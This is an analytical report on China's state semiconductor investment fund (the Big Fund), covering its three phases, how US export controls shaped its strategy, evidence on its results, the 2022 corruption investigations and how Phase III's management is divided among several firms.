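# Phase III of China's Big Fund and the country's chip strategy under US export controls

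## The first two phases of the Big Fund, 2014 to 2022

The China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or Big Fund, is a state fund that buys stakes in Chinese chip companies. Each of its three phases is a separate company. China registered the newest and largest, Phase III, on 24 May 2024 with a capital of 344 billion yuan (about $47.5 billion), according to company registry information reported by TechNode (2024). Phase III matters because US export controls, which require a licence to sell listed chips, tools and software to China, now keep Chinese firms from buying much of the foreign technology they relied on.

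Registered capital is the sum that shareholders promise, and they may pay it in over several years. The research institute MERICS, in *Semiconductors*, puts China's investment through the Big Fund since 2014 at more than 686 billion yuan. That is almost exactly the combined registered capital of the three phases, so it includes Phase III money that shareholders have promised but the fund has not necessarily spent.

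The fund originated in guidelines for the chip industry that the State Council, China's cabinet, published in June 2014. Chinese chipmakers were short of money, according to the trade publication Digitimes, and the government planned a national fund of 120 billion yuan. The government also saw dependence on imported chips as a risk to competitiveness and information security, as Ito (2022) explains in a University of Tokyo working paper. The guidelines called for China to narrow its gap with the leading countries by 2020 and for the main parts of its chip industry to reach the advanced international level by 2030.

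### How the fund works

State bodies and state firms supply the capital. In Phase I the Ministry of Finance put in 36 billion yuan, the investment arm of China Development Bank 22 billion, and E-Town Capital, acting for the city of Beijing, 10 billion (Luo Danglun, Song Duanduan and Xie Tianyi, *National Industrial Investment Fund and Enterprise Value*, 2023). The founders also included companies that had little to do with making chips, such as China Tobacco and China Mobile (Xinhua, *China sets up investment fund for integrated circuit industry*, 2014).

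The board sets the strategy and approves major projects. Sino IC Capital, founded in August 2014, makes the investments and manages the money. It was still the fund's sole manager in August 2022. Caixin's *Five Things to Know About China’s Scandal-Struck Chip Industry ‘Big Fund’* (2022) reported that corruption investigations had by then reached at least six current and former executives of the fund and Sino IC Capital.

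The fund buys shares in companies instead of giving them subsidies, and it expects to sell the shares later. It does not seek control of the companies. Its investment in SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, is typical. In February 2015 the fund agreed to buy 4.7 billion new SMIC shares for about $400 million. Electronics360's *China Pumps Cash Into SMIC* (2015) put the purchase at about 13% of the shares then in existence. In return, the fund could nominate one director. SMIC could spend the money on equipment, debt repayment or general purposes, according to SMIC (2015).

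The fund avoided venture investments, backed the leading firms in each part of the industry and planned its exit before it bought, according to a 2019 report by the broker Tianfeng Securities, which the industry association SEMI republished as *Retracing the Big Fund's Investment Route*. Some of those exits are now under way. Caixin's *China’s ‘Big Fund’ Trims Chip Stakes as Early Investments Mature* (2026) reported a series of sales in early 2026, including part of the fund's stake in the chip designer Anlogic. The fund plans to sell up to 2% of Anlogic, out of a stake of 5.73%, according to China Policy's *the Chip Big Fund is systematically divesting semiconductor holdings*.

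The Big Fund also invests in smaller funds that it runs with local governments or large chip companies. Local governments set up many more of their own. Japan's trade ministry, METI, put the budgets of these local funds at around 333 billion yuan in 2017, more than twice the size of Phase I. Any estimate of what the Big Fund itself achieved has to account for this other money.

### How a chip is made, and where China was weak

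Engineers first design the circuit with electronic design automation (EDA), software that helps them lay out the transistors and check that the design will work. A factory, or fab, then builds the circuit in layers on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. Three kinds of machine do the central work:

- Deposition machines coat the wafer with a very thin film of material.
- Lithography machines use light to print the circuit pattern on a light-sensitive coating. The pattern comes from a plate called a photomask. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines print most layers, and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines print the finest ones.
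- Etching machines remove the material that the printed pattern leaves exposed.

The fab repeats this cycle many times. Its process has a label in nanometres, and a smaller number generally means a newer process that fits more transistors into the same area. Mature-node fabs use older processes, which are good enough for power chips and most chips in cars.

Packaging firms then cut the wafer into chips, enclose them, connect them and test them. Advanced packaging joins several chips closely in one unit, for example by stacking them. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips placed beside an AI processor to supply it with data quickly.

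Chinese companies were strongest in ordinary packaging. According to Tianfeng, JCET became the third-largest packaging company in the world after buying the Singapore firm STATS ChipPAC in 2015, and Tongfu Microelectronics, which bought two plants from the US chipmaker AMD, ranked seventh in 2017. China was also well placed in etching, because TSMC, the leading Taiwanese contract chipmaker, used the Chinese toolmaker AMEC's machines in its 7-nanometre production lines.

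Other parts of the industry were much weaker. Tianfeng judged in 2019 that Chinese fabs were two generations behind in logic chips, the kind that do the computing, and that they imported nearly all their key tools and materials. China had more than 500 design firms, but their combined revenue was only 60–70% that of one US company, Qualcomm. Luo and colleagues list a domestic 7-nanometre process and an etching machine for 5-nanometre production among the industry's later breakthroughs.

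Lithography remained the widest gap. In September 2024, the better of two DUV machines that China promoted as domestic advances still had a resolution of just under 65 nanometres, and Chinese fabs kept buying from the Dutch supplier ASML. Photomasks still came largely from abroad in 2025, according to TrendForce's *China's Big Fund Phase III Invested in Lithographic Material Related Company* (2025). EDA was also a weak point, and the broker CITIC Securities expected Phase III to support it, along with equipment, materials and components.

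### Where the money went

Phase I raised 138.7 billion yuan, somewhat more than the government had planned, and invested between 2014 and 2019. According to Tianfeng, 98.7 billion yuan came from ordinary shares and 40 billion from preference shares. The breakdowns of the fund's spending come from brokers, the trade press and academics, who counted the deals in different ways.

| Who counted | Manufacturing | Design | Packaging and testing | Equipment and materials |
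|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tianfeng Securities, via SEMI | 67% | 17% | 10% | 6% together |
| Eastmoney Securities, via TechNode | 67% | 17% | not given | not given |
| CITIC Securities | 63% | 20% | 10% | 7% together |
| Luo and colleagues, partial list of deals | 47.8% | 19.7% | 11.0% | 1.2% and 1.4% |

TrendForce's *China’s “Big Fund III” Invested RMB 450 Million in Semiconductor Equipment* (2025) gives a fifth estimate, with 60–70% going to manufacturing and only about 1% each to equipment and materials. The lower figures for toolmakers are hard to reconcile with the brokers' 6% or 7%. The smaller funds may explain part of the difference. Luo and colleagues put 19% of the money they could trace in a separate category made up mostly of such funds, including a Beijing fund for manufacturing and equipment. But even if that category is excluded, equipment and materials make up only about 3% of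 the rest.

On any of these counts, Phase I spent more on fabs than on anything else, and very little on the companies that might have replaced the fabs' foreign suppliers. It started with fabs because China lacked production capacity, and a domestic toolmaker needs domestic fabs to sell to. But this meant China was adding factories that could not run without imported machines.

Phase II followed on 22 October 2019 with 204.15 billion yuan, according to eeNews Europe. US restrictions on Chinese technology companies were growing by then, and Luo and colleagues say Phase II focused mainly on upstream areas such as equipment and materials.

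The spending figures show a smaller change. The broker CSC Financial calculated that 75% of Phase II went into wafer fabs, and TrendForce puts equipment and materials at around 10%. That is a substantial increase on Phase I, particularly if the 1% figures are right, but fabs still took most of the money. For instance, Phase II put $1.5 billion into SMIC and, in 2023, 14.56 billion yuan into Changxin Xinqiao, a memory-chip company.

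### What the first two phases achieved

The strongest argument for the fund is the record of three manufacturers. Phase I invested nearly 16 billion yuan in SMIC, including a 27% stake in a subsidiary set up for processes of 14 nanometres and below. It also put about $922 million into a plant in Wuxi belonging to Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker. By the second quarter of 2021, SMIC ranked fifth in the world among contract chipmakers and Hua Hong sixth, though their market shares were only 5.3% and 2.6%. The Wuxi plant was built for mature processes of 90 to 65 nanometres, so it added capacity but did not bring Hua Hong closer to the leading edge.

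YMTC, a flash memory maker in Wuhan, is probably the stronger example. No Chinese company could produce flash memory before YMTC was founded in 2016. The fund invested nearly 19 billion yuan in the company, its largest single investment in Phase I. YMTC began mass-producing chips with 32 layers of memory cells in 2018 and introduced a 128-layer chip in 2020, which put it among the most advanced producers of the time. Phases I and II still hold about 12% and 11% of the company, according to TrendForce's *China’s Big Fund Phase III Pivot* (2026).

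The main example of the fund's failures is Tsinghua Unigroup, a state-linked chip conglomerate. It was one of the largest names on the fund's list of design investments, and it ended up in bankruptcy reorganisation. It had also been the fund's partner, together with Hubei province, in YMTC, which is perhaps the fund's best investment. Critics of Phase I complained more generally of a "scattergun" approach that was open to waste and fraud, according to eeNews Europe.

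Individual companies cannot settle whether the fund made a difference. SMIC and Hua Hong both existed long before 2014, and both might have grown without it. Luo and colleagues tried to answer the question statistically. They took 165 listed Chinese chip companies from 2014 to 2021, which gave them 1,014 yearly observations, and used a method called staggered difference-in-differences. It compares how a company changes after the fund buys in with how companies without fund money change over the same years. "Staggered" means that the fund entered different companies in different years. In simplified form, their equation is:

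Value = β × (1 once the fund has invested, otherwise 0) + company characteristics + company effect + year effect + error

The coefficient β is the change in value associated with the fund's entry. The main measure of value is Tobin's Q, a company's market value divided by what it would cost to replace its assets. With controls for factors such as size, debt and profitability, the estimated rise in Q after the fund invested was 0.722, roughly a quarter of the average of about 2.7 for companies without fund money. The ratio of share price to book value rose by 1.22. Comparing fund-backed companies only with similar ones reduced the estimated gain in Q to 0.443, which was still statistically significant. There was no significant effect for design companies.

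The same paper's method works only if the two groups were on similar paths before the fund arrived. Its year-by-year results suggest that they were not, although the paper says they were. Relative to the comparison group, the companies that the fund later chose had a Q 0.75 lower four years before its entry and 0.63 lower three years before, and both gaps are statistically significant. A year before entry, the gap was down to 0.13. No single year after entry shows a significant gain. The fund may therefore have picked companies that were already improving, which would fit its policy of backing leading firms.

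Even a sound estimate of company value would be a poor measure of technical catch-up. Investors may pay more for a share because they expect the state to support the company, whether or not its technology improves. According to the paper, the fund raised value partly through market confidence. The sample also leaves out unlisted companies, including YMTC.

Other studies have looked at innovation and productivity. Zhang Guoguo and Zheng Shilin (2021), in *National Industrial Investment Fund and Corporate Innovation*, used data on listed companies from 2009 to 2019 and found that the fund increased both spending on innovation and innovation output, mostly at large companies. *Research on the innovation incentive effect of the National Industrial Investment Fund* covers listed chip companies up to 2021 and also reports more innovation, mainly substantive innovation. *Corner Overtaking* reports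 higher productivity. These findings are better evidence than share prices that the money changed what companies did. But these studies, too, compare Chinese companies with other Chinese companies, so they don't show whether the companies narrowed the gap with foreign leaders such as TSMC.

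## US export controls and the launch of Phase III, October 2022 to May 2024

By 2022 the Big Fund had helped pay for many factories that depended on imported machines. On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales of such machines to China's more advanced fabs and sales of the most powerful AI chips to China. It tightened the rules on 17 October 2023. China raised the money for Phase III over roughly the same period. It would probably have launched a third phase without the controls, though they probably added urgency, and much of the press coverage treated the new fund as a response to them.

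### What the United States restricted

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) set two tests for AI chips. (The bureau is the part of the Commerce Department that writes export rules.) One test was the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, with a threshold of 600 gigabytes per second. The other was computing power:

trillions of operations per second × bits per operation ≥ 4,800

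A chip that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second reaches the computing threshold of 4,800, and so does one that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second. A chip needed a licence only if it also reached the threshold for connection speed, so a designer could keep the full computing power, slow down the connection and sell the chip to China without a licence.

The October 2023 revision closed this gap. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), the new rule replaced the connection test with one of performance density, which relates computing power to chip area. It also required licences for sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries anywhere in the world.

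The AI chip rules dealt with finished products. The rules on manufacturing mattered more to the Big Fund, because it owns shares in the companies that make chips. They reached different steps of production:

| Date | Measure | Production step affected |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | US list of restricted tools | Deposition, mainly of metal contacts and wiring |
| October 2022 | Licences for supplies and US staff at advanced fabs | All steps at those fabs |
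| October 2022 | Licences for goods used to build chipmaking tools in China | Making the tools themselves |
| December 2022 | Blacklisting of YMTC | All steps at one flash memory maker |
| 2023 | Dutch and Japanese tool controls | Steps that need advanced tools, including lithography |
| October 2023 | Longer US list of restricted tools | Lithography, etching, further kinds of deposition, heat treatment, cleaning, and work on EUV masks |

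The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) defined an advanced fab by what it produces:

- logic chips of 16 or 14 nanometres or below, with transistors that stand up from the silicon instead of lying flat
- DRAM, the working memory of computers, with a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less (half the distance between repeated lines on the chip)
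- NAND flash, which stores data, with 128 layers or more.

Exporters needed a licence to supply any item covered by US export rules for use in a Chinese fab that they knew made such chips. The bureau would normally refuse the licence if the fab was Chinese-owned and decide case by case if it belonged to a multinational.

These limits covered two of the Big Fund's largest investments, YMTC and SMIC's subsidiary for advanced processes, but Hua Hong's mature-node plant in Wuxi was well outside them.

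The 2022 list of restricted tools had only eleven entries, all for deposition machines. The licence rule for advanced fabs and the rule on "US persons" (US citizens, residents and companies) were much broader. From 12 October 2022, US persons needed a licence even to deliver or service foreign equipment at an advanced fab. This could affect machines a fab already owned, since toolmakers typically keep staff on site to help run them.

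The restriction on tool building matters most for what came later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) states that the restriction is meant to "inhibit the indigenization" of chipmaking equipment, because Chinese-made tools would make the limits on fabs obsolete. A Chinese toolmaker that took Big Fund money could therefore expect trouble buying US components.

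In December 2022 Washington put YMTC on a trade blacklist. YMTC had been on track to challenge established memory makers such as Micron in the US and SK Hynix in South Korea, according to *China is ‘doubling down’ on local chip development* (Lim, 2024). SMIC had been on the same kind of list since December 2020. Japan and the Netherlands then adopted tool controls similar to the US ones, as Reuters reported in *China to launch new $40-B state fund to boost chip industry* (Inquirer Business, 2023).

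In October 2023 the bureau extended its own list to DUV lithography machines that can align one printed layer with another to within 2.4 nanometres. For foreign machines between 1.5 and 2.4 nanometres, the bureau claimed authority however little US content they had, if the buyer wanted them for advanced chips. It exempted machines that the exporting country had on its own control list. The rule does not name ASML, but Chinese fabs relied on it as their supplier.

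The Bureau of Industry and Security judged that, with limited exceptions, fabs use the newly listed tools only for logic chips of 16 or 14 nanometres and below. Mature-node production was supposed to continue. The controls had not stopped all production of more advanced chips. Lim reports that SMIC made the 7-nanometre chip in a Huawei phone released in August 2023, which surprised the Biden administration.

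### The first response came from Phase II

China reacted through its existing fund, Phase II. In 2023 Phase II put about 13 billion yuan into YMTC, soon after the US blacklisted the company, and 14.56 billion yuan into the DRAM maker Changxin Xinqiao. Together these investments came to about 27.6 billion yuan, or 13.5% of Phase II's registered capital.

The YMTC investment may have been a rescue, but there are other possible explanations. YMTC was already Phase I's largest single investment, and the fund was resuming its work after a pause that followed the corruption investigations of 2022. The money could not buy machines that the United States refused to license, but it could pay for tools from other suppliers, including Chinese ones, and keep the company operating while its engineers adapted the production line.

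Chinese companies also expanded in less advanced chips, which the controls largely did not restrict. China responded to the restrictions by investing more in these chips, according to the Bloomberg report *Beijing answers Biden's CHIPS Act with the $47.5 billion Big Fund III* (Gao, 2024).

### How Phase III reached 344 billion yuan

Reuters published the first detailed news of Phase III on 5 September 2023. Two people familiar with the plan said the fund aimed to raise 300 billion yuan and that the authorities had approved it in the preceding months. One person said the Finance Ministry planned to contribute 60 billion yuan. Fundraising would probably take months more, according to the report in Inquirer Business.

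The size of Phase III was still uncertain in March 2024. Bloomberg's sources put it at more than $27 billion, above the 200 billion yuan of Phase II, in a report published on 8 March (Bloomberg Law, *China Readies $27 Billion Chip Fund to Counter Growing US Curbs*, 2024). They expected most of the money to come from local governments and state companies, and a smaller part from the central government. The city of Shanghai, China Chengtong Holdings and the State Development and Investment Corporation would each contribute billions of yuan, according to a summary of the report (Tom's Hardware, *China to give chipmakers $27 billion to counter U.S. sanctions*).

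The company China registered on 24 May had 19 shareholders. TechNode's *China’s Big Fund registers new chip company with $47.5 billion capital* (2024) lists the largest stakes from the official register, and Caixin's *China Piles $47.5 Billion Into ‘Big Fund III’ to Boost Chip Development* (2024) adds Shanghai Guosheng, a city-owned investment company. Four of the banks among the shareholders promised 21.5 billion yuan each (China Daily, 2024). The remaining amounts can be calculated from the totals.

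| Shareholder | Promised capital, billion yuan | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Finance | 60 | 17.44% |
| China Development Bank Capital | 36 | 10.47% |
| Shanghai Guosheng | 30 | 8.72% |
| ICBC, Agricultural Bank of China, Bank of China and China Construction Bank | 86 | 25.00% |
| Bank of Communications and Postal Savings Bank | 28 | 8.14% |
| Ten other state investors | 104 | 30.23% |

The six banks' 114 billion yuan is 33.14% of the capital, according to MNI's *China Establishes National Fund For Integrated Circuit* (2024). Without the banks, Phase III would have had 230 billion yuan, close to the figure Bloomberg's sources gave in March. The banks may account for most of the difference between that figure and the final total, although the original target of 300 billion yuan suggests that the planners had always wanted more than local governments and state companies would provide.

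No commercial bank had invested in the Big Fund before Phase III, Zou Juntao of the news service Cailianshe reported in *Commercial Banks Make Their First Appearance* (2024). Banks must hold capital against risky assets, and shares normally require a lot of it. An unnamed bank analyst told Zou that new Chinese rules had eased the requirement for shares that a bank buys for policy reasons with special approval from the State Council, so banks could invest in the fund while holding less capital against it.

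At 344 billion yuan, Phase III is slightly larger than the first two phases combined, which raised 342.9 billion. But its shareholders did not have to pay the full amount at once. In its *Announcement on the Investment in China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund*, China Construction Bank told investors that it "intends to contribute" 21.5 billion yuan, and Caixin reports that the bank has ten years from registration to pay in full.

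A Reuters article of 27 May, carried as The Star's *China sets up third fund with US$47.5bil to boost semiconductor sector* (2024), seems to contradict this. Citing the company database Tianyancha, it described the Finance Ministry's 60 billion yuan as "paid-in capital". But 60 billion is 17.44% of the 344 billion, so it is the ministry's entire promised share. The ministry is unlikely to have paid all of it within three days of registration, so the article probably mislabelled a promise as a payment.

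If all the shareholders paid in equal yearly installments over ten years, Phase III would receive about 34 billion yuan a year. The first two phases raised almost the same amount per year, on average, from 2014 to 2024. Each year's 34 billion would cover little more than another two investments like those in YMTC and Changxin Xinqiao. Phase III may well collect its money faster, since ten years is a deadline and the other shareholders may have different terms. Still, the headline figure alone does not show that China is spending faster than before.

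Comparisons with the US CHIPS Act have a similar weakness. Lim calls Phase III roughly equal to the act's $53 billion in incentives. The act includes $39 billion in grants, by Gao's count, as well as $75 billion in loans and guarantees. The Big Fund buys shares in companies rather than giving them grants to keep.

### Where the reported priorities came from

Phase III's official registration lists its business scope as private equity and venture capital funds, equity investment, asset management and business consulting, according to TechNode. It lists no technologies, so it gives almost no indication of what the fund would buy. The priorities reported in the news came from unnamed sources and brokers.

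The claim that Phase III would focus on chipmaking equipment comes from a September 2023 Reuters report, which attributed it to two people who asked not to be named. Reuters repeated the claim in May 2024, in an article carried by The Star, and credited its own earlier report. Tom's Hardware's *China pours more money into Big Fund III* then listed equipment as one of the fund's primary focuses without mentioning the unnamed sources. A reader who saw all three articles might think that three outlets had confirmed the claim.

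The claim is still fairly credible, because at least one of Reuters' sources knew the plan well. One person had also told Reuters that the ministry would put in 60 billion yuan, and the registration listed exactly that amount.

Those sources spoke of equipment in general, and Reuters did not single out lithography. Reporters made that link through the context they supplied. Tom's Hardware, for example, explained the focus on equipment by noting that ASML, Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron could no longer sell their most advanced tools to China. A fund for equipment would plausibly support lithography, where China was furthest behind, but this is an inference from China's needs.

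The evidence that the fund would prioritize high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is weaker. The Chinese news site Huanqiu, in *National Big Fund Phase III Established* (2024), reported a forecast by the broker Huaxin Securities that the fund was likely to prioritize HBM and other high-value DRAM, in addition to equipment and materials. The broker is unrelated to the fund's manager, Sino IC Capital, but the manager's Chinese name is also romanized as Huaxin, so the broker's opinion is easy to mistake for the fund's plan.

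Another reason for caution about Huaxin Securities' forecast of Phase III spending is that the broker was wrong about the first two phases. It said they had invested mainly in equipment and materials, but by every available count, fabs received most of the money in both.

CITIC Securities, by contrast, expected manufacturing to remain the largest category in Phase III, although it forecast more support for toolmakers and other suppliers. Bloomberg suggested only that Phase III "may provide funding" for the network of chip companies that China was building around Huawei, as Gao put it.

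### Was Phase III a response to the controls?

Some commentators, including Chinese ones, see Phase III as a response to Washington. Caixin's *China’s ‘Big Fund III’ Has Record Capital but Faces Larger Hurdles* (2024) called the fund a key part of Beijing's strategy to build its own chip industry and so "counter Washington's escalating export controls" on companies such as Huawei. Bloomberg Law described the fundraising as an effort to counter a US campaign against China's rise.

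Other sources describe Phase III as the continuation of an old policy. China Daily, a state newspaper, placed the banks' investment within "China's overall push to increase self-reliance in science and technology". Lee, in *China’s Big Fund 3.0*, notes the escalating tensions with the United States but traces the ambition to 2014, when China set up Phase I. The US government also treated self-sufficiency as existing Chinese policy. In its October 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security gave as a reason for the controls China's Five-Year Plan, which it said aimed at self-sufficient production of advanced chips. By that account, China's policy helped prompt the US restrictions.

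The timing suggests that Phase III continued existing policy. The three phases date from 2014, 2019 and 2024, so a successor to Phase II was due. The US could still have had some influence, because Phase II came when US pressure on Chinese technology companies was growing, but Phase I came before that pressure.

If Reuters' sources were right, the authorities approved Phase III some months before September 2023, so the US rules of October 2022 and the blacklisting of YMTC could have influenced that decision, but the rules of October 2023 could not. The later rules might have encouraged China to raise the total from 300 to 344 billion yuan, though the new money from the banks is an equally good explanation.

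The fund's size is weaker evidence than it first appears, because shareholders may have a long time to pay. It can also be interpreted in different ways. Linghao Bao, an analyst at the research firm Trivium China, told Lim that the sum suggested Beijing was "now more confident" of making real progress in chips. That would fit SMIC's success with the 7-nanometre chip. China also had reason to spend more even without export controls, because the United States and the European Union had committed nearly $81 billion to new chip production, by Gao's count.

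Equipment is the best evidence that US controls influenced Phase III. It was already a Phase II priority, but the controls changed the market for it. Before 2022, a Chinese fab had little reason to risk a new domestic tool when it could buy a proven foreign one. Bao argues that the controls made Chinese companies "more willing to seek domestic alternatives", and a toolmaker with willing customers is a much better investment. This would explain why the fund might now fully pursue a priority that Phase II had pursued only in part.

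Huaxin Securities forecast high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as a target of the fund in May 2024, and the United States did not restrict it until that December. This timing is weak evidence against a link between the controls and Phase III, because a broker's forecast cannot establish what the fund's managers intended. The AI chip rules of 2022 had also given China a reason to make its own AI processors, which need HBM, so interest in this memory could have grown out of the controls well before Washington restricted HBM itself.

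## The 2022 corruption cases and the management of Phase III

For its first eight years the Big Fund relied on one firm, Sino IC Capital, to make its investments. In the summer of 2022 the Communist Party's anti-corruption body began investigating the firm's former chief executive, several of its other managers and the president of the fund itself. China registered Phase III less than two years later and divided much of its money among three managers. Sino IC Capital still received the largest portion. China may have divided the money in response to the corruption cases, but other explanations fit the evidence at least as well.

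### The cases

The Central Commission for Discipline Inspection enforces discipline among party members. When it announces an investigation, it usually cites only "serious violations of discipline and laws", which generally means corruption. The announcement comes several steps before any conviction. The party may later expel the person, and the commission can pass the case to prosecutors, who decide whether to bring charges.

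Lu Jun, the first president of Sino IC Capital, came from China Development Bank and left the firm in late 2020. The commission announced its investigation in July 2022, and the party expelled him the following January. According to Cao's *Former China chip fund executive expelled from Communist Party for bribery, graft*, the party accused him of taking bribes, embezzling funds, abusing his power, and buying and decorating company properties for his own enjoyment. The commission then sent the case to prosecutors (Caixin, *Ex-Manager of China’s Semiconductor ‘Big Fund’ Handed Over to Prosecutors*, 2023), who indicted him in March 2024. Lim mentions only bribery charges, not the party's other accusations.

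Lu went on trial on 26 November 2025 in Baishan, in the north-eastern province of Jilin. Prosecutors accused him of taking more than 700 million yuan (about $100 million) in bribes. He was still waiting for a verdict in July 2026 (Tang Ailin, *Lu Jun Awaits a Verdict Half a Year after His Trial*, Caixin, 2026), and none appears to have become public by early December.

At the trial, Lu said that the Big Fund had already made 100 billion yuan by the time he left, and that many of its companies had yet to list their shares. That would be about 72% of the money Phase I raised. Even if the figure is right, it doesn't rebut the charge. A fund can make money in a rising market while its manager takes bribes from companies that want investment, so good returns are weak evidence that it was well run. The South China Morning Post's *Three more China chip fund executives caught in corruption probe*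 reports that stock market listings of state-backed chip companies also enriched some Big Fund executives.

On 9 August 2022 the commission announced investigations into three more people from Sino IC Capital: Du Yang, a former director; Yang Zhengfan, a deputy manager; and Liu Yang, a former manager. Yang Zhengfan also sat on the board of the toolmaker AMEC, which said the case would not affect its business. Ren Kai, a vice-president of Sino IC Capital, came under investigation in September. Investigators had also opened a case in July against Wang Wenzhong, a partner at a smaller fund under the Big Fund. The authorities had disclosed no results for Ren or Wang by January 2023, according to Cao.

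Ding Wenwu was president of the fund itself, whose board approved the major projects that Sino IC Capital then carried out. The commission announced his case about two weeks after Lu's. Its inspection team at the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handled the review, according to Bloomberg's *China Probes Head of State Chip Fund on Serious Law Violation*. More than four years later, no charge or verdict against Ding appears to be public, so it is impossible to say whether he did anything wrong or whether the fund's board failed to supervise its manager.

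Zhao Weiguo chaired Tsinghua Unigroup, the failed conglomerate that the Big Fund had backed, but he never ran the fund itself. He came under investigation in 2022, and prosecutors charged him the next year. On 14 May 2025 a court in Jilin convicted him of corruption and embezzlement and sentenced him to death with a two-year reprieve, according to Caixin's *China Sentences Former Chip Magnate to Death With Reprieve for Corruption* (2025). An AI-generated summary attached to that article puts the state assets he embezzled at more than 470 million yuan. The court will commute the sentence to life imprisonment after two years unless he commits further crimes, according to The Standard's *China hands Tsinghua Unigroup former chair suspended death sentence*. The court also fined him 12 million yuan for illegally earning profits for family and friends and for harming a listed company.

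Unigroup had closer ties to the fund than most of the companies the fund backed. Tang lists Beijing Unis Communications Technology Group, a Unigroup subsidiary, among the founders that signed the fund's charter in 2014. Unigroup was therefore both a part-owner of the fund and a recipient of its money, which was a conflict of interest whether or not anyone broke the law.

In the summer of 2022, officials had not confirmed any link between these cases, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s state-run semiconductor fund engulfed in scandal*. Journalists still often treat them all as one purge, and Caixin describes Zhao's case as part of a crackdown on the chip industry that centred on the Big Fund. Lu and Zhao both faced courts in Jilin, but this is weak evidence of a link because China often tries senior figures far from where they worked.

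It is also unclear how far disappointment with the fund's results contributed to the investigations. Local companies supplied 15.7% of China's chip market in 2019, up from 15.1% five years earlier, according to figures from the research firm IC Insights cited by the South China Morning Post. Lim says Beijing has investigated chip executives, fund managers and officials for wasteful spending as well as corruption. But the known accusations against Lu and Zhao are mostly about personal gain, not failed investments. The distinction matters for Phase III because managers who expect punishment for an honest loss will avoid the risky companies the fund is supposed to support.

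### The pause and the new president

The Big Fund made no new investments for some months after July 2022. It resumed in early 2023.

In March 2023 Zhang Xin replaced Ding as president. Zhang had been a senior inspector in the planning department of the industry ministry, according to Caixin's *China's Scandal-Plagued Semiconductor 'Big Fund' Gets New Chief* (2023). Ding had also been an official at that ministry before he joined the fund, so the ministry kept its influence. Zhang also leads Phase III as its legal representative.

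### Three managers instead of one

Phase III has placed much of its money in three sub-funds. In each, Phase III supplies nearly all the capital and another firm manages the investments.

| Sub-fund | Set up | Size, billion yuan | Share of Phase III's registered capital | Manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huaxin Dingxin | 31 December 2024 | about 93 | 27% | Sino IC Capital |
| Guotou Jixin | 31 December 2024 | 71.07 | 21% | An arm of the State Development and Investment Corporation (SDIC) |
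| National AI Industry Investment Fund | 17 January 2025 | 60.06 | 17% | A private equity firm under a Shanghai state-asset manager |
| Total | | about 224 | 65% | |

Themis Qi of The Standard reported the details of the AI fund, citing Qichacha, a platform for Chinese company information. The figures for Guotou Jixin come from DQ India's *China’s Big Fund Phase III invests in lithographic material related company*, which cites the research firm TrendForce. SDIC controls only the sub-fund, though DQ India's wording could suggest that it controls Phase III itself. The Finance Ministry is Phase III's largest shareholder.

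The exact sizes give a clue about incentives. Guotou Jixin has 71.071 billion yuan and the AI fund has 60.06 billion, and each figure is 1.001 times a round number:

71 billion × 1.001 = 71.071 billion

60 billion × 1.001 = 60.06 billion

Phase III probably committed a round 71 billion yuan to Guotou Jixin, and the fund's manager added one-thousandth of that, or 71 million yuan, of its own money. Private equity managers commonly put in 1% or more, so that they lose money when their investors do. If so, that incentive would be very weak here, and the state would have to rely on supervision instead.

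Some press coverage gives a different account of who manages Phase III. Shilov's *China starts Big Fund III spending*, which is based on a report by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, says that Sino IC Capital will manage it, as it managed the first two phases. The article also says that the fund will begin by investing 93 billion yuan. That is the size of Huaxin Dingxin, so the article may have confused one sub-fund with the whole of Phase III. Its figure of about $100 billion for Phase I's investments is also questionable, since that is around five times what Phase I raised.

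Alternatively, Sino IC Capital may manage Phase III as a whole and leave two of the sub-funds to other firms. Either way, the company information suggests that other firms manage about 131 billion yuan, or 38% of the registered capital.

It is not publicly clear who will manage the remaining 120 billion yuan. Sino IC Capital, the firm at the centre of the investigations, will manage 27% of Phase III if it gets none of that money and 62% if it gets all of it. Even 62% would be well below its share of the first two phases, which it managed alone. But it would amount to about 213 billion yuan, slightly more than the whole of Phase II.

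### What else changed

| | Phases I and II | Phase III |
|---|---|---|
| People | Ding Wenwu as president until 2022, then Zhang Xin | Zhang Xin |
| Owners | Finance Ministry, state companies and local state investors | The same kinds of owner, plus six state banks |
| Managers | Sino IC Capital | Sino IC Capital and at least two others |
| Length | Phase I made its investments from 2014 to 2019 and was still selling them in 2026 | 15 years, to 2039 |
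| Disclosure | Very little | Very little from the fund, some from its bank shareholders |
| Losses and liability | General guidance from 2025, after most of the investing | The same guidance, from almost the start of investing |

The fund remained state-owned, since the banks that joined are state banks. Their participation improved disclosure slightly because, as listed companies, they must report large commitments to their investors. China Construction Bank's ten-year payment deadline became public this way.

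The Big Fund still publishes very little and has no website. Even the appointment of its president became public through industry sources who spoke to Caixin. Outsiders have to piece together the fund's activity from company registers and the filings of companies it invests in. The sub-funds make this harder because they add another layer of ownership between Phase III and those companies.

The lengths of the funds are hard to compare directly because the dates usually given for Phase I, 2014 to 2019, are the years in which it bought shares, while Phase III's 15 years cover its whole planned life. A long life suits investments in chipmaking tools, which can take many years to develop, but it also means the people who choose the investments may leave long before anyone can judge the results. Lu left Sino IC Capital about six years after it was founded, and the investigation began almost two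 years after that.

The rules on losses come from guidance on government investment funds that the State Council's General Office issued in early January 2025. The office accepted that normal investment carries risk and told assessors to judge a fund over its whole life, not simply by the profit or loss of one project or one year. It also encouraged funds to exempt staff who acted diligently and followed the rules from liability for losses.

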